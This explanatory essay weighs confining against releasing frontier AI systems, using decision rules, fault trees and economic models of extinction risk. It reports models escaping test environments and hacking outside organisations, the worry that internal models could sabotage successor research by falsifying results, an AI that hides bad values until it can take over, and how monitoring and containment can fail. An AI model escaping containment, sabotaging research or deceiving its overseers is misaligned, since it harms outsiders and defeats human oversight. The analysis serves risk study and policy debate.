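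Some of the system's benefits don't depend on releasing it. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line without using the model that wrote it. A confined model could similarly help with drug discovery by proposing molecules for chemists to make and test. The clinical trials would take years whether or not anyone released the model.

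A developer can also sell products built on a confined model's work. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one approach under consideration is to offer advanced systems through business, science and mathematics applications without giving the public their full capabilities.

While a model is confined, the developer's staff choose which problems it works on. They are unlikely to think of a doctor's rare case or a small firm's odd accounting problem. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a broader complaint from researchers and start-ups, who argue that wide access is essential for competition and scientific progress. Start-ups would gain commercially from wide access, just as OpenAI and Anthropic would from tighter scrutiny of open models.

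Wide access matters most for defence against cyberattacks. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories of an open letter predicted that attacks would become more frequent and more complex in the following months. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their claim that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years. A developer can find faults in widely used software on its own, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but thousands of organisations must then repair their own systems. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor complained in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) that White House restrictions had made models harder to use for defence.

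Suppose hospital software contains 1,000 serious faults. Of these, 700 are in standard products that Larch's developer can buy and test in its laboratory, and 300 come from the way individual hospitals have set up their networks. Confinement prevents Larch from finding the 300, but not the 700. The developer could still find some of the 300 by giving Larch to a few security firms that work for hospitals.

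The developer also loses revenue. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that decisions such as delaying Mythos were costly, but thinks that other considerations left the company no choice in several cases. But as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models in response to complaints about their cost and how readily they refused requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

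Lost revenue matters to the company, but a government estimating the loss to society should not simply add that revenue to the lost benefits. Customers pay for a system because it is useful to them, so adding the two would count part of the same loss twice.

Those who confine a system may also accept these losses to guard against a danger that turns out to be small. OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019 partly because it feared a flood of misinformation, and Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls that fear overblown. The same article finds Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos Preview credible. The false alarm over GPT-2, which wrote plausible text, is weak evidence about the danger of Mythos Preview, because the newer model can break into computers.

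### What the restrictions cost

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power.

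The cost to the whole company depends on how much of its work it monitors:

extra computing as a share of the total = 0.20 × share monitored

If OpenAI monitored a quarter of the computing it uses to run models, that computing would increase by 5%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company hasn't disclosed the actual share. A spokesperson said customers would not pay for the extra computing.

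Tighter confinement also delays research. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, when it was satisfied with the new safeguards. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said that investigating the attack probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. That estimate doesn't include the delayed research.

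The delays can also affect safety research, because researchers need to run dangerous models to study them. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving its safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first.

The developer would still have some of these costs after releasing the system. It would have to monitor a model it offered through its own servers and isolate the successors it was training. If monitoring Larch costs $2 million a month in the laboratory and would cost $5 million with thousands of hospitals connected, confinement saves $3 million a month on monitoring.

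### Dangers that remain inside

A confined model may be more dangerous than its public version, because researchers often test variants without the usual safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* warns that an employee could use such a variant for a massive cyberattack, or have a model help send its own weights to a foreign government. Outsiders might also gain access, since the article describes AI companies' security as poor.

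A model used in research could do harm that is harder to see by sabotaging its successors. Transformer suggests that it might falsify a few numbers, bury inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends. The opportunity for such sabotage is growing. OpenAI said that over six months it had increased the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code a hundredfold, and Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code. These figures indicate how much work a model could interfere with, but are not evidence that any model has done so.

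Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the danger is like that of a new aircraft crashing onto people on the ground during a test flight. Some tests have already harmed outsiders. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked other organisations. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs. If incidents kept occurring independently at that rate, another 141,000 runs would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one. The risk varies between runs, because many tests may have offered no way out. The review may also have missed incidents.

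In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), several experts blamed the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic on human error, which had left preventable weaknesses in the test environments. This is a reason to improve confinement rather than release the model, because a model that attacks outsiders through an accidental opening could attack them more easily if it were allowed to use the internet.

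The incidents nevertheless made Anthropic more concerned about its models. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also said it had no plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, though it was not slowing development broadly.

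### Should the strongest models stay internal?

Anthropic's decision on Model 2 concerned a single system, but by 24 November 2026, Mills reported, people inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them to the public. Some also questioned whether the companies should train new ones at all. Supporters of internal use thought this could keep the most capable systems away from attackers while customers still benefited from products built with them.

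An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to do more security work. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither reply made clear whether the companies would keep their strongest models internal.

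Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. A company seeking profit might release a model too early, but it might also keep one for itself. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the incentive to keep models internal is growing. Preparing a model for the public takes staff away from building the next one, and the leading company may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models.

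Patel, a podcaster, wants a rule that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Amodei had proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, but without requiring release. Patel reasons that a model too poorly controlled for the public must be even more dangerous when it helps create a stronger model. He compares the practice to leaving a baby at home with a dog that is too dangerous for the park.

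This reasoning is persuasive about loss of control, but less so about misuse. A few hundred vetted researchers are much less likely than millions of strangers to include someone who wants a biological weapon, so a model can be too dangerous for the public but acceptable for research. Patel replies that monitoring too weak to catch a user building a weapon can't be trusted to catch a group of rogue agents. That gives the developer a reason to improve its monitoring before using the model for research, but publishing the model wouldn't by itself improve the monitoring.

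Patel would let companies add safeguards to the public version, and even make it refuse advanced AI research. Public use would then reveal less about the version researchers use internally. For example, a user who finds Fable 5's filters reliable learns little about Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers without them.

Brinton proposes a similar rule in *If it's not safe for the public*. He compared Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026 and found that the public models trailed by an average of about five points on a capability index. The gap rose to 5.4 points when he accounted for the period when Fable was unavailable. Withdrawing a public model can therefore widen the gap between what a company's staff and everyone else can use.

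### Power in the hands of a few

If only a few companies can use the strongest systems, they decide who benefits from them. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* describes choosing who gets access to frontier models as a new form of power, and expresses unease about leaving that choice to private companies. It also describes drawbacks to government control, for example if officials forced a company to sell to its competitors.

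Limited release gives outsiders some access, but the keepers choose which outsiders get it. Larch's developer could give its fault reports to one hospital chain and not another, leaving the second easier to attack. After the US government intervened in access to models in June 2026, investors and executives asked for clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. One of them, the start-up founder Siméon Campos, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that companies might manipulate the tests such rules depend on.

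Leicht, in *Locked Down*, worries that power is becoming concentrated in the state. He describes American officials limiting models to trusted partners and moving control of AI policy towards intelligence agencies. He doesn't see these steps as malicious, and expects them to continue because the security risks are real. But he warns that blind trust in the process may leave frontier AI under the control of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. He therefore looks for security measures that spread some of the power.

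Wide release would spread access, but it would also give attackers dangerous abilities. Keepers can reduce secrecy without releasing the system widely. Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, an arrangement Amodei proposed for the whole industry. These evaluators can warn others if a company abuses its position, but their access doesn't give anyone else a share of the system's benefits.

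### If rivals will release anyway

Keeping a system confined prevents less misuse if attackers will soon get a comparable one elsewhere. If release would cause a steady amount of extra harm,

harm prevented ≈ extra harm per month × months until a comparable system is available

Suppose releasing Larch would lead to two more serious attacks a month, and attackers will have an equally capable system in four months. Holding Larch back until then would prevent about eight attacks. Hospitals may also be able to use the rival system after four months, in which case they would lose only four months of benefits. A short lead therefore reduces both the harm confinement prevents and the benefits it withholds, so it doesn't by itself favour release.

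The leading companies are close together in capability. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI was already finalising a similar model, according to a source in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Eleven weeks later, a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described GPT-5.6 as having "Mythos-like" capability. Open-weight models trailed leading closed American models by just over four months, according to a September estimate by Mozilla cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

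None of these figures measures exactly how long holding a model back delays an attacker. OpenAI planned to give its similar model only to a small set of companies, so attackers could not necessarily use it as soon as it existed. The four-month lag is a general figure, and the lag for hacking might be longer or shorter. If Mozilla compared only published models, open-weight developers were further behind the unreleased ones.

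Another weakness of the argument from rivals is that every developer can use it. Suppose three companies have systems like Larch, and each would hold its system back if the other two did the same. If each expects the others to release, all three will. Each can then claim that the harm was unavoidable because the others would have released anyway, even though its own decision partly caused that harm.

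Releasing a system can also speed up the development of the rival systems that were given as the reason for releasing it. Amodei concedes that staying ahead accelerates the field, but he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Thezvi quotes a critic who counts Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place" among the company's failings. Even if the remark is true, it supports building advanced systems more directly than releasing them, since a company can lead with a model it doesn't release. The company may still need revenue from released models to pay for the next one.

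Amodei also believes that responsible practices spread because recruits and customers reward companies for them. If he is right, one developer's restraint makes others more likely to show restraint. OpenAI's plan to limit access to its own Mythos-like model fits this view, but OpenAI already had a limited-access programme, so it may have had its own reasons.

The argument also works only for misuse, since a second dangerous system could add to the risk of losing control.

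### Failure as a warning

Some people on AI safety forums argue that confinement is dangerous because it can delay a disaster until models are more powerful. On this view, if models keep improving and nobody soon learns how to align them with human intentions, a disaster will happen eventually. An early disaster would involve a weaker model, so it would probably do less damage, and it might alarm the public enough to prevent a worse one. They therefore consider a dangerous model in public use better than the same model secretly speeding up research inside a company.

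Patel hopes for a gentler warning, since he expects ordinary use of released models to wake up the public and governments.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, develop the harsher idea as a philosophical puzzle. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. At four feet above the ground she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but couldn't save her from falling. Giving her the chalk would turn a few broken bones into a fatal fall. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

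1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect an AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we expect the AI to have when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an apparently sound argument with a highly implausible conclusion, that we should not provide safety measures. Confinement would be one such measure. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and ask readers who reject the conclusion to say which premise is false.

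An optimist can deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, that each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, and that danger could briefly get ahead of safety even if both grew at the same rate. These are reasons to expect failure over a long enough period, but they don't make it certain.

Another objection is that a later failure need not be worse, because people can prepare to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such measures depend on the same fallible people, and that some losses, such as deaths, are irreversible. But they concede that one measure may both help prevent a failure and reduce its harm, just as handles on a cliff help a climber up and give her something to grab if she falls. Better defences at hospitals, for example, could stop some attacks and slow the rest.

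The most serious difficulty is that premise 3 concerns only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will be larger because it will hit the town, but you should obviously still save the village. They reply that the AI case is less certain, and that an early disaster might reduce the chance of a later one.

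The argument therefore depends on how much an early disaster would help. Suppose an unconfined AI would soon cause a disaster that killed 10,000 people, and that the shock would then prevent a later disaster of 1,000,000 deaths with probability r. Confinement prevents the early disaster, and the time it provides allows people to prevent the later one with probability q. The expected deaths are

without confinement: 10,000 + (1 − r) × 1,000,000

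with confinement: (1 − q) × 1,000,000

Confinement is better if q > r − 0.01, where q is the chance that the extra time prevents the later disaster and r is the chance that the shock of the early disaster prevents it. If q is 35% and r is 30%, expected deaths are 650,000 with confinement and 710,000 without it. If r is 60% instead, expected deaths without confinement fall to 410,000, and allowing the early disaster looks better.

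The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how people respond to a warning, though none came close to 10,000 deaths. A few months after the first escapes became public, the White House brought together the leading AI companies, which promised to police themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* also mentions calls in Congress for a ban on superintelligence, while Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissed the fears as a distraction. OpenAI did tighten its safeguards considerably. A larger disaster might provoke a stronger response, but people might also act hastily or blame the wrong cause.

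Nobody can choose how large a warning disaster will be. The agents that attacked Hugging Face issued their destructive commands only in a trial mode, and nothing guarantees that the next ones will. A developer that released a dangerous system to alarm the public would also be using people's deaths, without their consent, to persuade others.

A developer that wants to warn people how dangerous its system is can do less harm by keeping it confined, publishing its test results and incident reports, and letting outside evaluators confirm them. The report by Mills quickly alarmed politicians even though it concerned models that nobody outside the companies could use. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay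 action until the following year.

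## Weighing release against continued confinement

Release usually brings likely, moderate benefits and a small chance of enormous harm. To compare the two, a decision-maker can multiply the harm by its probability to get the expected harm, which is the average loss over many similar decisions. The decision-maker must also express lives and money in one unit, which many people dislike but regulators do routinely.

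### The decision rule

On this approach, a developer should release a system if

added benefit > (p1 × q1 − p2 × q2) × H

All the terms refer to the same period, such as the next year.

- The added benefit is what people would gain from release beyond what they already get from the confined system. It includes any saving on the confinement itself.
- p1 is the probability that a dangerous event begins if the developer releases the system. An attack that would cause mass harm if nobody stopped it is such an event.
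- q1 is the probability that nobody stops that event in time.
- p2 and q2 are the same two probabilities if the system stays confined. Their product is the baseline risk, which includes theft, escape and rival systems.
- H is the harm that follows if nobody stops the event in time.

Most of these terms come from the four questions about release. How dangerous the system is and what abilities it would gain from release determine p1. The speed of the harm and the keepers' ability to stop it determine q1.

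Suppose general access to Larch would bring $50 billion of added benefit in its first year, and that an attack nobody stopped would kill 10 million people. The US government generally values a life at $10 million when it sets safety rules, as Gilson (2026) explains in an article for Stanford's business school. H is then $100 trillion, and the break-even point is

$50 billion ÷ $100 trillion = 0.05%

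Larch should stay confined if release adds more than 0.05 percentage points to the chance of the disaster. Suppose the developer estimates the four probabilities as follows.

| | Dangerous event begins | Nobody stops it in time | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.10% |
| Confinement | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.05% |

A dangerous event is less likely under confinement, but staff are also less likely to stop one, because it would probably be a theft or an escape. Staff can be slow to notice these, as OpenAI was in July. The two risks differ by 0.05%, so the expected harm of release is $50 billion and the case is exactly balanced.

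A modest change in q1 can determine whether the developer should release Larch. If q1 is 0.4 instead of 0.2, release carries a 0.20% chance of disaster, the expected harm rises to $150 billion, and the developer should keep Larch confined. If q1 is 0.1, release is no more dangerous than confinement and the developer should release it. A developer in this position might learn more from rehearsing a withdrawal than from running another capability test.

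The rule can also support release when the benefit is small. If hospitals used Larch's reports to repair faults that attackers would otherwise exploit, release might lower the total risk, which would make the right-hand side negative.

With a larger H, the developer can tolerate much less added risk. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, H is $80,000 trillion and the break-even point falls to about 6 in 10 million. No test could establish that a system is that safe. By the rule of three, testers would need nearly five million clean runs to show that even one kind of misbehaviour was so rare.

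Real systems could cause several kinds of disaster, each with its own probabilities and its own H. The developer should work out the expected harm for each and add them up.

### Building the probabilities from parts

Disasters caused by AI are too rare to estimate their probability from past cases, so a figure such as 0.5% has to come from estimates for the events that could lead to one. Engineers do this for nuclear power plants with fault trees, diagrams that trace a disaster back through the events that could combine to cause it. Barrett and Baum drew a fault tree for an extreme case, in which an AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans, takes control from them and causes a catastrophe.

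Their tree has two main branches. On one, the AI becomes powerful enough to take over, which requires three conditions:

- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
- Somebody builds an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.

On the other branch, the AI uses its power to cause a catastrophe. This also requires three conditions:

- People try to give the AI safe goals and fail, or don't try.
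- The AI does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nobody deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

The catastrophe requires all six conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents it. Barrett and Baum break some of them down further. Containment fails only if the limits on the AI's self-improvement fail and the resulting superintelligence is also uncontained, either because the developers did not try to contain it or because it escaped. Attempts to give the AI safe goals can fail because of a mistaken theory, an error in implementing it, or interference by an adversary, among other causes.

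An analyst using such a tree multiplies the probabilities of conditions that must all hold, estimating each one assuming the earlier ones hold. If any one of several independent events would be enough, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each does not happen and subtracts the product from one.

Larch's 0.5% could come from a small tree with one branch for misuse and one for loss of control.

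| Branch | Conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A serious attacker gets an account (10%), gets past the safeguards (20%) and can turn the faults Larch finds into a mass attack (20%) | 0.4% |
| Loss of control | Larch would do serious harm without instructions (3.4%, the figure after one passed test), and enough hospitals let it change live systems (3%) | 0.1% |

Either branch would be enough, so p1 = 1 − 0.996 × 0.999, or about 0.5%.

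The misuse figure is right only if attackers who get past the safeguards are no more skilled than those who don't. Suppose instead that one attacker in five can complete both steps and the rest can complete neither. Each step still succeeds 20% of the time, but both now succeed together 20% of the time instead of 4%. The misuse branch rises from 0.4% to 2%, and p1 to about 2.1%. With q1 at 0.2, the expected harm of release becomes about $370 billion. The developer would have made a serious mistake by treating the steps as independent, even though every number in its tree was correct.

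The structure of a tree can be uncertain too. Barrett and Baum did not know whether an AI needs safety measures both before and during its self-improvement, or whether one set would be enough, so they marked such places with an "AND/OR?" gate. If each set fails 10% of the time, independently of the other, the chance of failure is 1% if one set is enough and 19% if the AI needs both. They suggest giving each version of the gate a probability. With equal weights, the overall chance of failure would be 10%.

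The fault tree contains no numbers because its creators thought many of the values too uncertain to estimate without much more research. It also covers only an AI that seizes control, so it would need new branches to cover misuse. It has boxes for "other" causes, but nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of unidentified causes. A fault tree is therefore better for showing which safeguard matters most than for reliably estimating the total risk.

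In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) put numbers into the tree, mainly as an illustration, to see how much expert disagreement matters. Nick Bostrom expects that an AI with bad values might behave well until it is strong enough to take over. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks such an AI would give itself away first, because it is difficult to keep up a web of lies. If Goertzel is right, people are more likely to discover the problem while they can still contain the AI.

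Baum and colleagues found that allowing for such disagreements can greatly change the estimated risk. They also found that the best level of confinement depends on how well people can judge an AI's values and how easily they can give it good ones.

The way an analyst averages expert opinions can also change the overall estimate. Suppose one expert gives each of three necessary conditions a 90% chance and another gives each 10%. Multiplying each expert's figures gives overall estimates of 72.9% and 0.1%, which average 36.5%. If the analyst averages the experts' figures for each condition before multiplying, every condition gets 50% and the overall estimate is 12.5%, about a third as much.

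### How much risk are the benefits worth?

The economist Charles Jones has studied how much risk of extinction people should accept for the sake of AI's benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, people should keep using it until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

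In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, people should use the AI while this ratio is below ten, so they should start using it. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises. They should stop when it reaches ten.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under one standard assumption, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a more cautious assumption, satisfaction from consumption has an upper limit, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk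 is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side is only 5, and they should never start under either assumption.

In a second model, Jones assumes that the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI, and calculates the highest risk worth accepting.

| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
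| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Under the two more cautious assumptions, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1% or 2.6%. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more, because they directly offset the risk of death. But Jones's example is extreme, since halving the death rate in his model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. A developer should also count only the years of life that a confined AI could not provide.

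No one can use these results to decide whether to release a real system. Jones made up the yearly risks to show how the trade-off works. He also left out the options of spending money on safety or waiting until the risk is lower. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of his work posted on an effective altruism forum, adds the option of a pause and allows for economic growth without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting high risks.

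### How much is it worth spending to reduce the risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. Someone who values their life at $10 million should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000.

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety, and the disaster either happens at the end of the period or never does. Jones's main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction over ten years and places no value on future generations. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the people alive today also cared about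 one future generation as large as their own, the best share would rise to 29.5% of GDP.

Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. According to Gilson, 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones considers the right amount far larger than current spending. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

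In a third of the runs, however, the best level of spending was zero. This happens when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. If the risk in Jones's main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best level would be zero. The average also depends on the ranges he chose. Across runs, he assumed that spending a year's GDP would eliminate anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk. The result therefore shows that large spending is easy to justify if it works even moderately well, but it is not evidence that safety spending works.

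Larch's developer can apply the same reasoning to its safeguards. If q1 is 0.4 and better monitoring would cut it to 0.2, the expected harm of release falls by $100 billion a year. Society should be willing to pay up to that much for the monitoring, provided it does halve the chance of failure. The developer would therefore do better to consider improving its safeguards than to choose between release and confinement with the ones it has now.

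A single value for every life hides differences between the people at risk. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from higher living standards and may accept a gamble that rich people would refuse. The $10 million figure is also American and comes from decisions about small risks. Multiplying it by 8 billion gives hundreds of times the world's yearly output, more than anyone could pay, so the figure is suitable for weighing small probabilities but not for putting a price on humanity.

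### When the probabilities are guesses

A critic could accept the arithmetic but object that its inputs are invented. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. Lohn argues that a single probability mixes up two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance, and that ignorance is the larger of the two for AI.

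Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four might. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between 1/6 and 4/6, even though one in three of the sides you have seen has a star. Lohn calls the lower figure the Belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it. The upper figure is its Plausibility, meaning what remains after you subtract the evidence against it. The gap between them is due to your ignorance of the other three sides.

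An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% may have solid evidence, a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and the rest against. The same estimate could also come from someone who knows almost nothing, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. A government should treat these two estimates differently. Lohn recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

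Larch's developer could do the same with the added risk of release. If good evidence puts this risk between 0.01% and 0.03%, the developer doesn't need an exact figure, because the whole range is below the break-even point of 0.05%. If the evidence can't exclude a risk of 2%, a best guess of 0.04% is a poor reason for release. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility do not always work as lower and upper limits on a probability, especially when experts contradict each other. But the developer can at least use a range to check whether its uncertainty could change the decision.

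A developer that releases Larch for $50 billion of benefits is acting as if the added risk were below 0.05%, even if it refuses to estimate the probabilities. Writing an estimate down gives others a chance to challenge it.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The rule can give strange results when H is extremely large. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) considers a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. On average, releasing it would kill 8,000 people, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one technical product. If the calculation also includes Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in the future, the average rises to 10 billion deaths.

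Philosophers compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a slight chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Häggström points out that any ordinary act has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914. Someone who followed the reasoning strictly could therefore hardly cross a street. Häggström gives the figure of 8,000 deaths serious weight but isn't willing to forbid a release on that basis alone.

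In practice, weighing tiny risks of extinction would also make the decision depend on which remote possibilities people happened to think of, since no evidence could distinguish a risk of one in a million from one of two in a million. In Larch's case, a one-in-a-million chance that release causes extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion, which outweighs the $50 billion of benefits. But somebody else might suggest that confining Larch carries the same risk, perhaps because the world would then lack a defence against a worse AI, and the two guesses would cancel out.

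This objection is much weaker when the probabilities are larger. People insure against a 1% risk of death, and governments regulate such risks. The case for caution also doesn't depend on counting future generations. In a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already requires governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Häggström now considers arguments about the distant future an impractical detour, because he thinks AI threatens people alive now. In his subjective judgement, the current risk is more than 10%.

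### Risks imposed without consent

Häggström asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge begins to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5, though the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people he would put at risk. The benefits of GPT-5 would be far greater than five minutes saved, but the possible loss would also be far greater than the deaths of everyone in one car, and nobody knew its probability.

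OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month and no catastrophe followed, but this does little to show that the release was the right decision. The driver would land safely 99 times in 100 if he jumped the bridge, but the 1 in 100 chance of a crash would still make it wrong to try.

Häggström cites as a precedent the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. Some of the physicists had wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question, and their report, dated 1946, found this very unlikely but recommended further work. Häggström sees a similarity in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was probably not yet able to replicate by itself and also called for more research. In both cases, those in charge went ahead without fully ruling out the danger and without the rest of the world's agreement to the risk.

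The comparison is more persuasive about consent than about evidence. The physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, and scientists now know that the explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, later told an interviewer that the possibility had never worried him. AI developers have no comparable theory for calculating what a system will do. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students nevertheless want companies to calculate the odds of losing control of a very advanced AI before they release it. Such a calculation would have all the weaknesses of a fault tree, but it would force companies to state their assumptions.

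Consent matters all the more because the developer collects the profit while others bear most of the risk. In the version of Larch where q1 is 0.4, release raises the chance of disaster by 0.15 percentage points. Suppose the developer would make a profit of $5 billion from release but would lose everything it owns, worth $1 trillion, if disaster struck. Its expected loss is only $1.5 billion, so it expects to gain from release. For society as a whole, release brings benefits of $50 billion and an expected harm of $150 billion. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it will tend to accept risks that are bad for society.

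The decision rule partly corrects this problem because it counts harm to everybody. But it adds up gains and losses without regard to who gains and who loses. Release could satisfy the rule even if one group got all the benefits and another faced all the danger.

Asking everyone for permission is not a workable remedy, because no large project could go ahead if each person had a veto. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, argues that a process without individual vetoes shouldn't be called informed consent, because people could not opt out. Häggström therefore looks to democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

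A defender of release can reply that nobody consents to confinement either. A patient who dies because hospitals could not use Larch to find a fault has also suffered from someone else's decision. The rule counts that death the same as one caused by release. Many people would give it less weight, because they think exposing someone to a new danger is worse than withholding a new benefit. Anyone who agrees with them should require the benefits of release to exceed the harms by more than a small margin.

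### Three rival rules

Cost-benefit analysis is only one way to decide. Another is to set an absolute risk ceiling and forbid release if the chance of disaster, p1 × q1, exceeds it. A third is to consider only the added risk, p1 × q1 − p2 × q2, and permit release if it is small enough.

The Trinity test may have had an absolute limit on acceptable risk. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that the physicist Arthur Compton decided the project should continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Scientific American gives his estimate as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. Both figures go back to a magazine interview Compton gave in 1959, so they are weak evidence of what anyone decided at the time.

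The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name the highest risk of extinction they would accept in exchange for AI's benefits. He calls this number the Faust parameter and puts his own at 2%, partly because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström, who reports the proposal, warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50% after 35 releases (1 − 0.98³⁵). To keep the total at 2%, each of the 35 could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

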